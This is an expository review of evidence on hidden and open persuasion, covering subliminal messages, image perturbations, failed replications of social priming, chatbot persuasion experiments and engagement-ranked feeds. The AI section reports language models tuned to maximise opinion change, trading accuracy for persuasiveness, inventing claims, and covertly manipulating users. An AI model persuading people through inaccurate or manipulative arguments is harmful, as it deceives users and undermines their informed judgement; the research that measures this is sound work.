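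Ruch, Züst and Henke went further in 2016, reporting that subliminal messages had affected decisions many minutes later. Earlier work had mostly used familiar items. According to PsyPost (2017), the newer argument is that people can also combine several pieces of hidden information, store the result and use it when they make a decision. PsyPost gives the example of a message that a certain politician will lower taxes. If people can absorb such a statement without consciously seeing it, hidden messages could affect how they vote as well as which drink they buy.

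This result does not directly contradict the 1996 finding. Greenwald's team measured how a hidden word affects the very next response, and that effect could vanish within a tenth of a second while some memory of the word remained. However, the evidence for the longer-lasting effect depends more heavily on the awareness check, because one conscious glimpse of a message can leave an ordinary memory that easily lasts half an hour. The study also conflicts with a good deal of evidence that hidden effects fade quickly. In the closest comparison with shopping, Smarandescu and Shimp found no effect after 15 minutes. Independent teams would need to repeat the result, with strict tests of what people saw, before anyone could rely on it to judge how long hidden persuasion lasts.

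### Which limits apply to an altered picture

The nearest precedent for a perturbation is a word hidden in an advertisement. From the 1970s, the writer Wilson Bryan Key told large audiences that advertisers airbrushed the word "sex" into ice cubes and crackers. Vokey observes that if Key's readers could see the words in his photographs, the words were not subliminal. The defenders writing in Skeptical Inquirer accepted that embedded messages have no effect. This does not show that perturbations would also fail, because nobody had optimised the airbrushed words against a model of vision. The experiments with robust models show how much that optimisation matters.

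In each of the successful drink experiments, people already had a need that the product could meet, the message came just before they chose, and it promoted an option they already found acceptable.

The second condition is the least likely to apply fully to altered images. A flashed word disappears within milliseconds and leaves only a fading trace, whereas a perturbation stays in the picture and is there every time someone looks at it. An online shop can show the altered photograph beside the "buy" button, so any effect would have little time to fade before the shopper chose.

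An election is different, because most voters are not looking at the candidate's picture when they vote. The influence would have to last in memory, and the perturbation experiments recorded people's answers while they were looking or moments afterwards. It might last, because a voter who consciously decides that a face looks honest can remember that opinion long after forgetting the picture. Similarly, the longest-lasting effects of hidden stimuli came from linking them to something visible. But the perturbation would first have to change the voter's opinion, and it would be competing with all the recognisable features in the picture.

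Altered images, like subliminal messages, should influence most purchases only when people already have a motive to buy. A hidden word or altered pixels that make a drink look more attractive will not sell much of it to people who aren't thirsty. It is less clear that judgements of faces depend on a motive, because people make them readily without wanting anything from the person. A test of trustworthiness might therefore show an effect in people with no particular motive, although they would still need some willingness to support a candidate before that judgement led to a vote.

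That willingness is part of the third condition, which should apply in full because it concerns the decision, not how the message reaches the viewer. The experiments offered ordinary soft drinks, and many people only mildly prefer one to another. They did not get anyone to choose something they disliked, and an influence that can tip a choice between iced tea and water may be far too weak to move a committed voter. Similarly, one of the face-blending experiments found its effect among independents and people with weak party ties. If perturbations do influence votes, undecided people are the most likely to respond, and there may be enough of them to affect the result of a close race.

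## Behavioural priming and the base rate it supplies

In most priming research, people plainly see the cue, often words in a puzzle, but don't notice its influence on what they do next. From the 1990s, social psychologists reported that such cues could change complex behaviour. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people primed with the word "professor" did 13 per cent better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans". Other teams have since repeated many of these experiments, and their results show how often claims of this kind have proved true. This base rate can serve as a starting estimate for untested claims, such as the claim that perturbed portraits change votes.

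### Words about old age

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows gave students what looked like a language test, forming sentences from scrambled words. For some students, the words included ones associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". A helper secretly timed the students as they walked down the hallway afterwards, and those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. Only one of 19 students questioned afterwards seemed aware of any influence. In another of their experiments, students who had unscrambled sentences about rudeness were more likely to interrupt an experimenter's conversation.

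The proposed explanation is that the words bring old people to mind, the thought of old people brings slowness to mind, and the idea of slowness affects how the person walks. The first two steps resemble ordinary word priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse". The last step, from an idea to an action, was the new claim.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, saw two weaknesses in the walking study. The experimenter who handed out the test could have known which version each student had, and the helper used a hand-held stopwatch. The team repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students, sealing the tests in envelopes and hiding infrared sensors in the hallway to time the walk. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds on average and the others took 6.39, a difference that chance could easily explain. The words were also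 not entirely hidden, since primed students who were asked to choose among pictures of four social groups picked the old person more often than chance would predict.

The team then tested whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. Ten new experimenters tested 50 students, and this time they knew which students had seen the old-age words. An hour's briefing led half of the experimenters to expect those students to walk more slowly and the other half to expect them to walk faster. To strengthen this expectation, the team made each experimenter's first "participant" an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters timed the walks with stopwatches, while the sensors recorded the true times.

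| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The original effect reappeared only with experimenters who expected it. Experimenters who instead expected faster walking recorded a speed-up of more than half a second that the sensors did not detect. Expectations therefore seem to have affected both how students walked and how experimenters timed them.

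Doyen and colleagues still thought that the words played some part, because the primed students did not speed up when experimenters expected them to walk faster. That evidence is thin, with only about a dozen students in each group. Their first experiment does not settle the matter either, because a study of 120 people would have had only a 44 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the average size reported for behavioural priming.

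### Hundreds of published successes

That average, d = 0.35, comes from Weingarten, Chen and colleagues' (2016) *From Primed Concepts to Action*, which combined 352 results from 133 studies. In each study, participants saw words linked to an action or goal, and researchers measured their behaviour, such as how many puzzles they solved or how much they helped someone.

An average of reported results will be too high if researchers don't report studies that failed to find an effect. Weingarten and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that looks for a shortage of small studies with weak results, adds hypothetical ones to restore the balance and recalculates the average. One version added nine results and lowered the average to 0.31, while another added 58 and lowered it to 0.21. They also compared unpublished studies, which averaged 0.10, with published ones, which averaged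 0.39.

The team also ran a p-curve analysis, which uses only statistically significant results. Very small p-values should outnumber those just under 0.05 if an effect is real, but p-values should cluster just under 0.05 if researchers kept trying analyses until one worked. The team found no such cluster and concluded that selective reporting could not explain all the evidence. However, the curve was so flat that it suggested the studies had less than a 33 per cent chance of detecting the effects they were looking for. A typical study had 24 people in each group, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of average size. Raising that to 80 per cent would take 143 people per group.

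In a newer and more favourable meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 862 results from 351 studies. They found an average effect of 0.37, which they considered robust to tests for bias. But adding studies cannot remove a bias that most of them share, and corrections for that bias work only if their assumptions about how results went missing are right.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

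Replications avoid much of this problem when researchers report them whatever the outcome. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 groups. Ten findings held up and an eleventh received weak support. The two that failed were both priming effects, one claiming that seeing a flag makes people more conservative and the other that seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system. BITSS's *A replication example* reports that each effect reached statistical significance in one group, and that the flag result was opposite to the predicted direction. If an effect weren't real, about two of the 36 groups would still reach significance by chance.

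These results are directly relevant to the concern about altered images, because both tests used visible cues and measured political or social attitudes. Money priming also did poorly elsewhere. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* describes a widely cited 2006 experiment in which students given subtle reminders of money worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help. Mac Giolla and colleagues list a 2019 re-examination of that experiment among the attempts that ran into difficulty.

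Their own review covers 70 close replications of 49 priming findings, with more than 30,000 participants. A close replication follows the original materials and procedure as exactly as possible. The results depended almost entirely on who ran the study.

| | An original author took part | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
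| Average effect (d) | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The low power of small studies cannot explain the right-hand column. Suppose all the effects were real and each independent team had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one. If the tests were independent, the chance of 52 failures would be 0.8 to the power of 52, or about 1 in 100,000. If none of the effects were real, about one test would succeed by luck, and there would be a 27 per cent chance that none would succeed.

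The successful replications by original authors are harder to interpret. They may know how to run the experiment properly, or they may have passed on their expectations, as the experimenters in Brussels did, or chosen their analyses after seeing the data. Filing a plan in advance limits researchers' freedom to choose analyses this way. One of the 27 replications with such a plan succeeded, and the other 11 of the 12 successes came from studies without a plan.

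### The defenders' replies

Defenders of priming argue that its effects depend on conditions nobody fully understands, which they call hidden moderators. A cue that worked on American students in 1996 might fail on Belgian students in 2012 because the words have different associations. This could plausibly explain any one failure, but if the conditions were right in some laboratories and wrong in others, results should have varied more than expected by chance. Results from the 52 independent replications did not, so more than 160 researchers would all have had to miss the right conditions. In Many Labs, too, success depended much more on the finding being tested than on who the participants were.

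Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, are not hostile to priming, but they count only one success in 17 attempts to repeat priming effects across several laboratories, and they doubt that one. It found that people expected "consumers" to save less water than "individuals", which may only reflect that "consume" is the opposite of "conserve". Baumeister and his colleagues suspect that participants in multi-site replications are too bored for priming to work. These projects often discard 20 to 40 per cent of their participants for careless answers, and checks sometimes show that the manipulation did not take hold. A study meant to make people sad, for example, cannot test the effects of sadness if nobody becomes sadder.

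Baumeister and colleagues also found that, among the 36 multi-site projects they reviewed on priming and other topics, none of the complete failures had involved live social interaction. They link this to motivation, and the 2016 meta-analysis offers some support, with an average effect of 0.44 when people cared about the outcome and 0.21 when they did not. But a live experimenter can also convey expectations to participants. Even if motivation does explain the pattern, that gives little reason to expect hidden mass persuasion to work. A person scrolling past a candidate's photograph is unlikely to be more engaged than a paid volunteer, and has no experimenter present to hold their attention.

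A fairer complaint is that the independent teams may have picked findings they already doubted when choosing the 35 different ones they tested. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, accept that priming research, like most psychological research, had problems, but object that replicating hand-picked studies is not a systematic examination of the field. Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random, but argue that it still puts the burden of proof on those who believe in the effects.

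Sherman and Rivers also discuss within-person designs, in which each participant responds many times, sometimes after a prime and sometimes after a neutral cue. In the walking study, each student walked once, so the researchers had to find a small effect among large differences in walking speed between students. Comparing people with themselves removes those differences, and averaging many responses reduces the remaining noise. Mac Giolla and colleagues left these designs out because most reports lack the figures needed to calculate a comparable effect size, so their result of zero out of 52 does not apply to within-person studies.

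The forced-choice experiments on perturbations also collected many answers from each person, so they are more like the sensitive word-recognition tests than the walking study. This design suits quick responses whose influence fades before the next trial, but it is hard to apply to a vote, which a person casts once.

### Three starting estimates

A single base rate for "priming" would combine claims with very different replication records. The estimates below are judgements informed by the replications, and readers could reasonably choose somewhat different numbers.

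For immediate effects on simple judgements, a base rate of about 50 per cent seems fair. Word-recognition priming is well established, but effects on opinions of people are less secure. In 1979, Srull and Wyer found that hostile words made people judge an ambiguous character called Donald as more hostile. A large replication, *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), found a difference in the predicted direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero on one measure. It still concluded that the method does not produce an effect that is "practically and routinely detectable", so an immediate influence can exist but be too weak to use.

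A reasonable starting estimate is that 5 per cent of claimed priming effects on consequential behaviour are real. None of the 35 independently tested findings replicated. A standard rule for estimating a rate from few cases adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 37, or about 3 per cent. Rounding up to 5 allows for sceptics having chosen fragile findings to test and for the tests having missed real effects. The rate could also be 10 per cent. In that case, if each test had an even chance of detecting a real effect, there would still be a 17 per cent chance of seeing no successes. But 5 per cent is probably the better estimate for consequential behaviour, because many of the original studies measured things like trivia scores and puzzle-solving, and people care more about votes and large purchases and have more reasons to resist a push.

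There is hardly any evidence about lasting effects on beliefs. In the studies Weingarten and colleagues collected, only 20 per cent of the comparisons put another task between the cue and the behaviour, and the delays they cite as examples were three, five and eight minutes. The average effect did not shrink noticeably over such delays, but they excluded studies that measured only attitudes or beliefs. The flag and money cues did not change attitudes even immediately. If the chance of an initial change in belief is 5 per cent and one in five such changes lasts for weeks, the starting estimate for a lasting change is 1 per cent. The one in five is a guess and is probably too high.

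### How a base rate changes the weight of one study

Suppose a research team reports that a perturbed portrait made people more willing to vote for a candidate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is true:

odds after the study = odds before × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false)

If the study was as small as a typical priming study, it had a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the claim is false and the team honestly used the usual 5 per cent threshold, the study had a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive in the predicted direction, because half of false positives point the wrong way. The result is therefore 8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.20 ÷ 0.025).

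Among 1,000 such claims with a base rate of 5 per cent, 50 are true and 950 are false. Small studies will produce positive results for 10 of the true claims and about 24 of the false ones. Only 10 of those 34 claims are true, so a positive result raises the probability that a claim is true from 5 to about 30 per cent. At a base rate of 50 per cent, the same result would raise it to 89 per cent.

| Starting estimate | After one small positive study | After one large positive study |
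|---|---|---|
| 50% (immediate judgement) | 89% | 97% |
| 5% (consequential behaviour) | 30% | 63% |
| 1% (lasting belief) | 7% | 24% |

The large study in the last column has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If a large independent study confirmed the small voting study, the probability that the effect is real would rise from 30 to 93 per cent. A claim with a low base rate can therefore be established, but it takes more than one successful study.

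These figures assume that the team chose its analysis in advance and reported it honestly. If the team could try several outcome measures and report the best, it might get a positive result 20 per cent of the time when the claim is false and 40 per cent when it is true. A positive result would then be only twice as likely if the claim is true, and would raise the claim's probability from 5 to just under 10 per cent.

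Even the 5 per cent figure may be too high for an untested idea. It comes from published findings, each of which already had one reported success, and many ideas fail before anyone publishes them.

### Are perturbations like primes?

Veerabadran and colleagues cite the priming literature when they discuss the possible harm from their 2023 findings. They do not mention its failed replications, although the Many Labs results had been public for nine years. Because of those failures, the citation supports the concern about behaviour less than it would have in 2000.

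The priming record is probably too pessimistic for perturbations, because failures with hand-picked cues are weak evidence about what a good automated search could find. Psychologists chose their words and pictures by intuition, perhaps with help from a survey, and then kept them fixed, whereas a program optimises each perturbation against a model of vision. In the 2023 experiment with robust models, optimised changes usually misled people, while random noise barely affected them.

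A perturbation also acts more directly, because the viewer is judging the perturbed portrait itself. The old-age words had to influence an unrelated action through a chain of associations. An immediate effect on how the face looks is therefore more plausible than an effect of scrambled words on walking speed.

But optimisation helps only with a goal the program can measure. Nobody has a network that accurately predicts whether a particular voter will change sides. Optimising for a poor substitute measure may change only that measure, as happened with two of the three methods for calming pictures.

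Priming research also shows the risk of extrapolating from immediate responses to behaviour. Psychologists had good evidence that a word can speed up the recognition of a related word, but when they went on to claim that words could change behaviour, independent teams could not confirm it. The perturbation experiments likewise support only claims about immediate judgements, and their effect on behaviour has not been tested.

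The low base rate should not count against the perception results. The three large experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are much stronger evidence than one small positive study, and they would leave even a sceptic fairly confident. Mac Giolla's distinction between teams suggests one caution, because many of these researchers had also worked on the 2018 experiment. Gaziv's separate group used much larger changes, so an independent team repeating the test at a pixel limit of 2 would strengthen the evidence for the weakest and best-hidden effect.

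For a claim about votes or purchases, the 5 per cent estimate is the better starting point, perhaps with an allowance for optimisation. Someone who thinks optimisation doubles the chance of success would start at 10 per cent, and one small positive study would then raise the probability to 47 per cent, which still leaves the claim slightly more likely to be false than true.

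## Open persuasion by AI systems

A chatbot can tell a voter why a policy would help, answer the voter's objections and offer more evidence if the first argument fails. Someone who relies on hidden changes to images, video or sound gives up these abilities in exchange for influence that the audience does not notice and opponents cannot easily answer. How much they lose depends on how persuasive AI systems can be when they argue openly.

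### Policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Adults in the UK had text conversations with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. According to a summary of the version published in *Science*, 42,357 people took part and gave about 77,000 responses.

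On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group. A slight change in everyone could produce the same average as a complete change in a few people, so the figure does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.

Conversation also persuaded people more than a written message did. Reading 200 words by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while talking to it moved them about 9. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that, on controversial American issues, interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were large enough to detect a gap of three or four points, which smaller studies can miss, but the issues and countries also differed.

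Opinions of presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned people to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. More than 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes each, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, although Science News reverses the directions of the two American shifts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points in their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American, and voters in all three countries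 moved towards the candidate they liked less.

These voters knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Open persuasion therefore seems to work even when people are warned about it, whereas in the soft-drink experiment by Verwijmeren and colleagues, a warning protected people from the influence of a hidden brand name.

### Debaters, canvassers and real money

Many of the same researchers also compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on ten UK policies, with 4,055 participants. Each participant had text conversations with a human or an AI system, typically lasting 14 minutes, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

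The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
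|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people's opinions by about 13 points, and no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. The coached debaters were members of the original group who returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. In comparisons within each experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

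A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Donations of real money are stronger evidence than ratings, but people had only £1 to give and few object to the cause.

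### What makes the conversations persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions. The models shifted people's views by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques long used in human persuasion, including framing arguments around the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

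The 2026 team tested the role of information by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. An ordinary AI reply contained 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's reply contained 54 words and took 95 seconds. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This restriction also changed the length and pace of the messages, so it does not prove that the number of claims made the difference. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average effect. These group averages do not show why individuals were persuaded. People may have added up the evidence, found among many arguments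 one that suited them, or taken a long list as a sign of a strong case.

#### Training for persuasion

After a language model's initial training on a large body of text, developers shape its behaviour through post-training. For this step in the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which started at 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

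The method resembles the search for a perturbation, since in both a program looks for whatever raises a network's prediction. However, this network was trained on measured changes in people's opinions, and the researchers confirmed on new participants that its choices worked. Perturbation researchers have no comparable data on which pixel changes alter political opinions. Even with this advantage, the gains were modest.

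Personalisation added less, raising the effect by an average of 0.43 points from a baseline of 8.5. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others with details such as age and party as well. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly better than a generic one. Larger models were more persuasive, but the 2025 results imply a gain of only about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them.

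#### The cost in accuracy

A separate AI system with web access rated 81 per cent of the claims in the 2025 conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell in many of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

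The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones. Still, people were poor at detecting the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

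#### What the hidden route leaves out

A perturbation makes no claims, and claims are what best explain the effects of persuasive conversations with AI. It also can't respond to doubts. Its advantage is secrecy, but a chatbot can provide some of that too. In a manipulative conversation, a person can read and answer every argument without knowing who chose it or why. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured belief changes in 1,035 people immediately after such conversations with a language model.

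An argument leaves a record that the listener can save, check or show to someone else. A manipulator who fears exposure more than failure might accept a much weaker form of influence to avoid leaving that record.

### How much remains after weeks or months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided early evidence that a conversation with AI can have a lasting effect on what people believe. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20 per cent, so someone who began at 80 on the 100-point scale would typically end at about 64.

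In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the central findings still hold. The ten-day and two-month follow-ups come from the first experiment, which has 748 people in the corrected data. The table compares this result with later ones.

| Conversation | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
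| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues | belief down about 20% | 2 months | reduction still present |
| Candidates, Lin and colleagues | 2 to 3 points | 1 month | about a third |
| UK policies, GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | about 9 points | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| UK policies, AI, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
| UK policies, human persuaders, same study | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
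| Donations, AI, same study | 21 pence in the pound | 4.5 months | no detectable effect |

Political opinions drifted back much further than conspiracy beliefs did. This may be because voters keep hearing about taxes and immigration from others, while few people hear new arguments for a particular conspiracy theory. The conspiracy dialogues also addressed each person's own evidence, and a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Although the effect lasted, most participants still believed the theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

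The long follow-up in 2026 is the most informative about politics. It reached 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations, and found that about 14 per cent of the effect remained. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, roughly the loss the 2025 study found in the first month, only 1 per cent would have remained after five months. This suggests that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts much longer, though the two studies used different models and issues.

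The estimate of 1.9 points is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the team did not preregister the follow-up. But politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain a remaining effect, because people who had only pretended to agree would have little reason to keep pretending ten months later. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

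Studies of other subjects, with shorter follow-ups, have found less fading. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), two groups of about 60 people talked with chatbots that favoured either moral duties or good overall consequences. Both groups still showed the influence two weeks later, although the duty group had partly reverted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people, some of whom had talked with an AI about the limits of their knowledge, and found no detectable fading of the effect after 14 days. Two weeks is too short to show whether these changes would outlast the political ones.

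Changing someone's belief about one claim also doesn't necessarily improve their judgement of others. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people used an AI over four weeks to help them tell true information from false. Their accuracy in judging new items without the AI declined from week to week.

### Political video against the same words

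All of these conversations used text, whereas a perturbation acts through pictures or sound. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) describes two large randomised experiments in which some people watched a political video and others read the same content as text. Those who watched were more likely to believe that the events had really happened, but video was only slightly better than text at changing attitudes.

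A convincing fake video could therefore make many people believe that a politician said something, but have much less effect on what they think of the politician's policies. The result also gives some reason to doubt that small visual changes could move political opinions far. If a speaker's whole face, voice and manner add only a little to the persuasive power of the words, a faint alteration to the face would probably have little effect. But an optimised change might influence viewers in ways that ordinary footage does not, and trust in a candidate may depend more on appearance than support for a policy does.

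The experiments may understate video's advantage in practice, because participants had to look at what the researchers gave them. Tech Policy Press quotes the researchers as cautioning that people scrolling through social media may be more likely to notice a video than text. Video could then influence more people, even if each viewing has nearly the same effect as reading.

The footage was also genuine, and Wittenberg's team left manipulated footage to later work. She told MIT News that researchers needed to understand video's role in persuasion before they could find ways to combat deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). The nearest comparison for AI-generated pictures is the choice experiment by Cherep and colleagues, in which the edits to photographs of houses and hotels were also easy to see.

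### From paid conversations to real campaigns

Many people have warned that AI able to out-persuade experts could be highly disruptive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as one such warning, but they also give reasons to expect smaller effects outside their experiments. Their participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk, whereas a campaign must first get people to open a conversation with a chatbot and then keep them reading long, factual replies for about 14 minutes. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation may also respond differently to one.

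Voters in a presidential race already know a great deal about the candidates and hear from both sides every day, which may explain why the American voters moved only a few points. The British experiments mostly asked about single policies, on which people may have had less settled views. In an election, an opponent could also use an equally persuasive chatbot, which might cancel out much of the effect.

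A change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues describe earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So although the amount of information best explains the change in opinions, it may be a poor guide to what gets people to vote.

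Field evidence is scarce. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but these reports do not measure how many opinions or votes the conversations changed. The experiments on policies and candidates recorded what people told researchers, not how they voted. To measure the effect on votes, a campaign would have to offer AI conversations to a randomly chosen part of the electorate and compare that group's turnout or results with the rest, counting everyone who received the offer, even if they ignored it.

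## Feeds tuned for engagement

Researchers have much more field evidence on an older form of influence, the ranking of social media feeds. Facebook, Instagram and X use software to decide which posts each of their hundreds of millions of users sees, and in what order. Users can read and dispute every post they see, but they can't tell how a different selection would have affected them.

### How the loop works

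Engagement optimization means choosing or ranking content to maximise clicks, viewing time or other measured reactions. Companies differ in the details and often change them, but the basic cycle has four steps:

1. The program gathers candidate posts, and a model predicts how likely this user is to like, share or answer each one, or to keep watching it.
2. The program combines the predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores first.
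3. The platform records what the user does, including which posts the user scrolls past.
4. The company retrains the model on these records, and the cycle starts again with better predictions.

A simple version of the score is

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · expected viewing time

where P is a predicted probability and the company chooses the weights w. Nothing in the formula refers to what the user believes.

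A feed tuned for engagement can favour content that changes beliefs, even if nobody intends this or knows about it. Suppose a user likes 4 per cent of posts about gardening and 6 per cent of posts by an angry commentator. The program will show the commentator more often, because his posts are 50 per cent more likely to get a like. If they gradually persuade the user, who starts liking 10 per cent of them, the retrained model will rank them higher still. The change of opinion appears in the data only as a higher rate of likes.

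A model that predicts only the next reaction rewards persuasion after it has happened. If a company instead trained its system to maximise visits over the following months, a post that made someone angrier about politics could be credited with that person's later visits. Tuning a feed for engagement can also work against persuasion, since posts that convince people but bore them will be ranked lower.

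### Very small effects among very many people

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread through text (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). It withheld some of their friends' posts with positive words from one group, and some with negative words from another. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. People had little chance of noticing, because the feed already left out much of what their friends wrote.

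The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every 25 posts at about 40 words per post. Their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points.

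Cohen's d was 0.02 for the two main effects. The researchers report a d of 0.001 for the rise in negative words, which seems to be a mistake. With about 310,000 people in the comparison, the standard error of d is about 0.004, so an effect of 0.001 would have been too small to distinguish from chance. Their test statistic of 2.71 corresponds to a d of about 0.01, and the same conversion reproduces their other three values.

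Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect size (d) of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Veerabadran and colleagues later made a similar argument from scale about perturbations. But words are an uncertain guide to feelings, because someone who reads cheerful posts may write in the same tone without being any happier. Kramer and colleagues point out that imitation can't explain why the opposite kind of word became more common, although those effects were weaker.

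The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. They wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words when the program withheld positive posts and 0.3 per cent fewer when it withheld negative ones. A company that wanted more activity would therefore have had a reason to show cheerful posts, even if it didn't care about anyone's mood.

Facebook had treated acceptance of its data use policy as consent. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, though the law did not require it to.

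### A reminder to vote

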